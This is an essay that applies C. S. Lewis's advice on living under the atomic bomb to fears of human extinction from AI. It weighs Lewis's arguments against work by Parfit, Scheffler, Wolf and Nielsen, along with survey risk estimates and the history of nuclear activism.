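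The pastor wrongly defines AGI as "complete consciousness, created via algorithm". The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Whether such a system would be conscious is a separate question, and AI could kill people without being conscious. He also lists an uncontrollable superintelligence separately from catastrophe and calls it the least likely outcome, although loss of control is central to most arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

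These mistakes barely affect the pastor's use of Lewis, but the argument he builds on Lewis is weak. He says that if human beings were only atoms, we would have no reason to worry about AI. But a mother who believes that her son is made of atoms still has a reason to pull him out of the road. The pastor's warning about distraction is more useful, because Lewis's list could encourage people to use small pleasures to avoid thinking. Still, it is hard to draw the line where he does, because sending your sister a silly cartoon of the family dog is not so different from playing darts.

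### Never putting survival first

Near the end of the essay, Lewis says that our spiritual law requires us "never to put survival first: not even the survival of our species". He says human survival is not worth having "unless it can be had by honourable and merciful means", and that people should follow love and temperance even when these seem suicidal. The National Catholic Register's extract keeps this passage but cuts the whole argument against naturalism, so its readers get the rule without the reasoning that led Lewis to it.

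He then predicts that a determination to survive by any means is the thing most likely to destroy a nation or a species. This is somewhat plausible, because a country that will do anything to survive gives its neighbours a reason to attack first. But Lewis offers no examples, and his readers could remember a counterexample. In May 1940 Winston Churchill promised "victory at all costs", saying that without victory there would be no survival, and Britain survived. Lewis's moral rule doesn't depend on the prediction, however, since he would forbid shameful means even if they sometimes worked.

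The rule conflicts with making the prevention of extinction the top priority only if "top priority" means that it overrides everything else. Lewis would not object to a woman who gives all her spare money to reducing AI risk, because she thinks it the most important cause, but refuses to lie or kill for it. The conflict arises when someone calculates that a terrible act would be worthwhile. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. On those numbers alone, a person could justify murdering a thousand people to achieve that reduction.

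Anscombe, who had criticized Lewis's argument about reason, agreed with him on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings. She held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, whatever disaster it might avert. She also argued that the bombings seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on Japan's unconditional surrender.

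Lewis's rule may also apply to people who justify racing to build powerful AI by saying that a rival will otherwise build it first. He never considered such a race, so this is an inference. Some people in the race fear for their own company or country. Lewis would probably tell them that they are following what he calls the law of "competition and grab", and that a nation's survival doesn't excuse dishonourable means. Others say that they are protecting everyone, because the rival would be more careless. Lewis would then ask about their means. A company that builds a system it believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone is exposing billions of people to that chance without their consent, which is hard to call merciful. Anscombe's point about Japan also raises the question of whether the race is unavoidable or only seems so because nobody has seriously tried to negotiate a halt.

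His prediction fits this case better than it fits Britain in 1940. Suppose each of two companies would spend two more years on safety tests if it had no rival. Each skips the tests for fear of the other, and the world gets two untested systems instead of one tested one. But a company that tries to stay ahead could still claim to follow the rule if it kept up its tests, told the truth about the danger and was willing to lose. The rule would also forbid opponents of AI from attacking researchers, even if they were sure the attacks would save humanity.

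A secular reader can accept most of this, since plenty of people without religion think some acts are wrong even in an emergency. The absolute version is harder to accept. Lewis could say that extinction with honour is better than survival without it partly because he thought the honourable dead would still exist. Someone who thinks death is final may reasonably decide that telling one lie is justified if it saves eight billion lives.

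## The case that AI risk is a different kind of danger

Lewis's rule about survival limits what people may do to prevent extinction, but it doesn't settle how much the prospect should trouble them. Plague, raiders and motor cars killed some people while others carried on, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive. It might also be more likely than most of the dangers on Lewis's list, and people might still be able to stop it.

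### The end of everyone

Lewis has an answer for the reader who can accept her own death but not the end of civilization. He asks what she thought would eventually happen to civilization before the bomb appeared. Astronomers expect the Earth to become uninhabitable, and physicists expect every sun to run down, so if nature is all there is, "the whole story is going to end in NOTHING". Lewis can't get excited about the bomb shortening life's span, because even billions of years would be very short compared with the lifeless time before and after.

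Lewis admits that the timing matters to people. Even on a ship that is certain to sink, nobody would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. But he thinks passengers who had always known the ship would sink would be less "desperately excited" by this news than passengers who had vaguely imagined that it might arrive somewhere.

The LessWrong commenter who accepted Lewis's point about individual deaths objected to his point about extinction. The commenter wrote that it would be "a difference of considerable importance" if something wiped us out thousands to millions of times sooner than nature would. The factor could be larger, since a billion years is fifty million times as long as twenty years.

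Lewis's argument also proves too much. Compared with an endless time without life, sixty years are as negligible as sixty seconds, yet nobody would tell the parents of a sick child that it hardly matters which she has left. People live in the time before the end, and more of that time is worth more to them even if nothing lasts forever.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used the same long future to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million people, whose descendants might rebuild. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion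 years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history. That loss would matter to someone who cares about the sum of happiness, and also to someone who cares mainly about science, art and justice, because the best work may be still to come.

Lewis could reply that people who never exist don't miss anything. He has some support from the modern philosopher James Lenman, who argues that, since humanity will end some day, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether it ends sooner or later. But even Lenman thinks each generation has good reasons of its own to prefer that it end later.

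Parfit was right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his comparison on members of the British public, using 80% dead instead of 99%. Of the 213 participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was the bigger one. The share rose to 50% in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% in a group told that any survivors would have a very long and happy future. Most people who dread a catastrophe are therefore probably thinking first of the deaths, which is the fear that Lewis's opening addresses. His imagined reader, who says that death isn't what bothers her, may be less typical than he supposed.

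#### Work without a future

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asked how the prospect of extinction would affect people's lives beforehand, which is closer to Lewis's subject than Parfit's question of how bad extinction would be. In one scenario, you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people have become infertile, so nobody dies early but no new generation is born.

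Scheffler thinks that in either case many activities would seem less worthwhile. Cancer research is the clearest example, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Researchers already work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see, but knowing that everyone else would die soon after them would spoil the work.

This is a problem for Lewis's opening, which argues that we were all going to die anyway, so we should carry on much as before. A cancer researcher could accept that she was always going to die and still have good reason to stop her research. Lewis's advice holds up better for other items on his list. Scheffler expects friendship to stay important, perhaps more so than now. He is less sure about books and music, which James's main character, an Oxford don, keeps trying to enjoy, with little success. Winning at darts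 never mattered outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it matter less. But Scheffler suspects that people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that matter, and they might not want the rest if little else mattered.

Scheffler also makes the bolder claim that in some ways the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, calls this a fallacy, because the people in James's novel face two losses, their own deaths and the lack of anyone to replace them. In his analogy, a traveller crossing a desert with apples and oranges can manage without the apples but would die if she then lost the oranges too. This doesn't show that oranges are worth more than apples. Hiller's criticism seems right, but the objection to Lewis still holds, because suffering both losses is much worse than suffering one.

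Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, thought that more activities would remain worthwhile than Scheffler allowed. According to a blogger's reading notes, *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), she argued that many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something to their own generation, so they might well continue their work, and that caring for other people would keep its meaning. She agreed with Scheffler that people would be unhappy, but thought their lives could still be meaningful. On this view, a teacher whose pupils had a year to live could still give them an absorbing morning with a poem, though drilling them for an exam two years away would be pointless.

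All of this assumes the end is certain. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 10%, a cure is still worth looking for, just as a pension is still worth paying into. Wolf makes a similar point at the end of her reply. Because doomsday is only a scenario, she says, "once again, we have a reason to cure cancer" (quoted on the philosophy blog Delight Springs, 2016).

A very distant end troubles people much less. Scheffler's example is a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the doctor can assure him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler says Alvy might have a point if it were going to happen soon after his death. He suggests that people simply don't know how to think about billions of years. Wolf found the difference troubling,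 since she expects rational people to have a reason for it.

Many human projects need decades or centuries to achieve their aims, but hardly any need a billion years. A medicine that cures people for a thousand years has done everything its inventor could have hoped, and the death of the sun won't undo that. Extinction next year would prevent those cures. A reader can therefore be calm about the eventual end of life that Lewis describes and still be very worried about extinction soon.

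Lewis's best reply is to drop his comparison of nature to a sinking ship, since the advice that opens his essay doesn't depend on it. If extinction would be as bad as Parfit thought, that is a strong reason to try to prevent it, but it doesn't make an evening of dread any more useful.

### The size of the risk

Whether AI is only "one more chance" of early death, as Lewis said of the bomb, depends on how large the risk is. If a 35-year-old believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years, and the risk is the same every year, then her yearly chance *p* of dying this way satisfies (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.9, so *p* is about 0.53%. If she puts the twenty-year chance at 1%, *p* is about 0.05%.

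In recent American life tables, a 35-year-old has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within the year from all ordinary causes. AI is more than twice as dangerous to her as everything else combined under the higher estimate, and about a quarter as dangerous under the lower one, which is closer to what Lewis had in mind. At 75, the ordinary risk is above 3% a year and far exceeds both estimates. At ten it is only around 0.01%, so even under the lower estimate, AI is several times as likely to kill a child of that age this year as everything else combined.

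AI risk is probably not constant from year to year, though it is convenient to assume so. If the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet, the risk may be close to zero for some years and then very high for a few. The yearly average would then overstate the danger at first and understate it later.

Experts don't agree on which estimate to use. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate was a 6% chance of human extinction this century. That is about 0.08% a year if spread evenly over 75 years, and it covers every cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. In a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe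 loss of power. More than a third of those researchers said at least 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares would go far higher. These estimates can't be checked against a record of past human extinctions, so they are best read as informed opinions.

Lewis has a good reply here, because some of the dangers he chose were enormous. The plague of 1563 killed roughly a fifth of London's people in one year, about forty times the yearly risk that a 10% estimate implies. Londoners who survived it kept working and bringing up children. The advice in the essay's opening was meant for people facing large risks as well as small ones, although Lewis's scorn for "long faces" suits small risks better. A person who accepts the 10% figure isn't ridiculous for looking worried.

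The size of a risk affects what is worth doing about it. It would be odd to spend a lot of money and effort on preventing road deaths but none on preventing something believed to be far more dangerous.

### A danger people can reduce

Seven years after Lewis's essay, a group of eminent scientists gave the public very different advice. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Bertrand Russell presented to the press in London in July 1955, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Lewis thought people dwelt on the bomb too much, but the manifesto's eleven signatories complained that people "scarcely realize in imagination" that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren.

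The American editor Norman Cousins had said much the same within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. In an essay on Cousins's editorial, Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, quotes him as saying that the bomb's destructive power "must be dramatized and kept in the forefront of public opinion". If Cousins and Russell were right, Lewis's advice could do harm by calming people whose alarm might have led them to act.

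#### Did fear help to control the bomb?

Cousins went on to chair SANE, an American group that campaigned against nuclear tests, and Krepon says that its pressure helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. In *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), the historian Lawrence Wittner argues much more fully that popular protest repeatedly pushed governments towards restraint. In the late 1950s, parents learned that tests were putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's bones. Campaigners turned this fear into a specific demand for an end to the tests. Cousins also carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

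But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the leaders, and both governments wanted to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. The treaty didn't end the arms race either, since it let the superpowers keep testing underground.

The evidence from the 1980s is similarly mixed. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and five years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit. Others point to Mikhail Gorbachev, the weak Soviet economy or Ronald Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. Public fear probably helped in both decades, but no one can say how much. It helped where people organized around something governments could do, but most frightened people never joined a campaign.

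Fear also helped build the weapons. Krepon says supporters of nuclear weapons fear falling behind a rival more than they fear catastrophe. People who work on AI can have the same two fears, and they may act on the fear of falling behind when they should act on the fear of catastrophe. A campaign that makes everyone more frightened could therefore either speed up a race or slow it down.

#### Choosing among futures

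In *Which Future?*, a talk at the Astera Institute in January, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) applies the nuclear example to AI. The institute's motto is "The future, faster", and Nielsen asks its staff which future they want to reach. He argues that technology does not follow a fixed path, because people can invent only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and their ideas and institutions affect which fraction. He calls optimism that refuses to acknowledge real threats "foolish", but he is still an optimist. He says it is often hubris to assume that a problem has no solution because nobody has found one yet.

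One of Nielsen's heroes is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Rotblat later signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and co-founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. Nielsen credits the conferences with helping to bring about treaties that he says are "likely" the reason his listeners were alive. No one can show that this is true, but Rotblat is a good example of someone who took the danger seriously and got on with useful work.

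Nielsen's comparison with fire is more helpful for ordinary life. People make buildings safe, rather than matches, through better materials, alarms and inspections, and he cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on this. Because other people have done that work, a family can reasonably play cards all evening without thinking about fire. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, and Nielsen says people are nowhere near having a convincing programme for it, so it could be complacent to be as calm about AI as the family is about fire.

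#### What Lewis allows

Lewis can answer most of this. "Working" is the second item on his list, and he condemns huddling, which no one would recommend as a precaution. He says the question of whether our own actions might hasten the end "concerns us very much". A ship's engineer who hears that the boiler may explode should go and look at it, and nothing in the essay contradicts that.

Lewis's own examples support this reading better than he seems to have noticed. Doctors were already curing syphilis with penicillin when he wrote. Within a decade there was a vaccine against polio, a common cause of paralysis at the time, and engineers went on to make trains and cars much safer. These dangers were old and familiar, but people still reduced them, presumably while living the kind of ordinary life Lewis recommended.

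Lewis never tells his readers to do anything about the bomb, and someone who reads only the opening could conclude that nothing can be done. For most people, that conclusion may be a greater danger than panic. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, ahead of only transport and car crashes. A writer addressing the general public about AI therefore has little reason to begin, as Lewis did, by saying that people think about the danger too much, though saying so makes more sense to someone who already reads about AI risk every night.

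The right advice also depends on what the reader can do. Participants in the same study thought, reasonably, that governments were the most able to reduce extinction risks, followed by companies, and that ordinary citizens were the least able. For an official who drafts AI laws or an engineer who trains powerful systems, "working" is the item on Lewis's list that needs the most thought. Lewis assumed that a person's job was harmless. An engineer whose job may be adding to the danger can't simply keep working as usual, and might have to do what Rotblat did. Nielsen, who took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, chose to stop working on neural networks, though he admits to doubts about that decision.

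A retired bus driver has far less influence, but he still has some. He can vote, write to his representative and give a little money. If a million people each decide that one letter makes no difference, their representatives will hear from none of them. Once he has done these things, Lewis's advice suits him well. Luc Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, points out that people who can do very little to change the world find ways to make it easier to bear and even enjoyable, rather than simply accepting it. An evening at the pub is one of those ways.

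The opening is least helpful to people who could work on AI risk but haven't committed to it, such as a student who could become a nurse or retrain to work on AI safety. When Lewis told Oxford students to keep studying in 1939, the government was deciding who would be called up, and those it left at university could assume they were free to stay. Nobody is going to call up a student to work on AI, so she has to decide for herself whether she is needed, and Lewis's list of sensible and human things doesn't help her decide.
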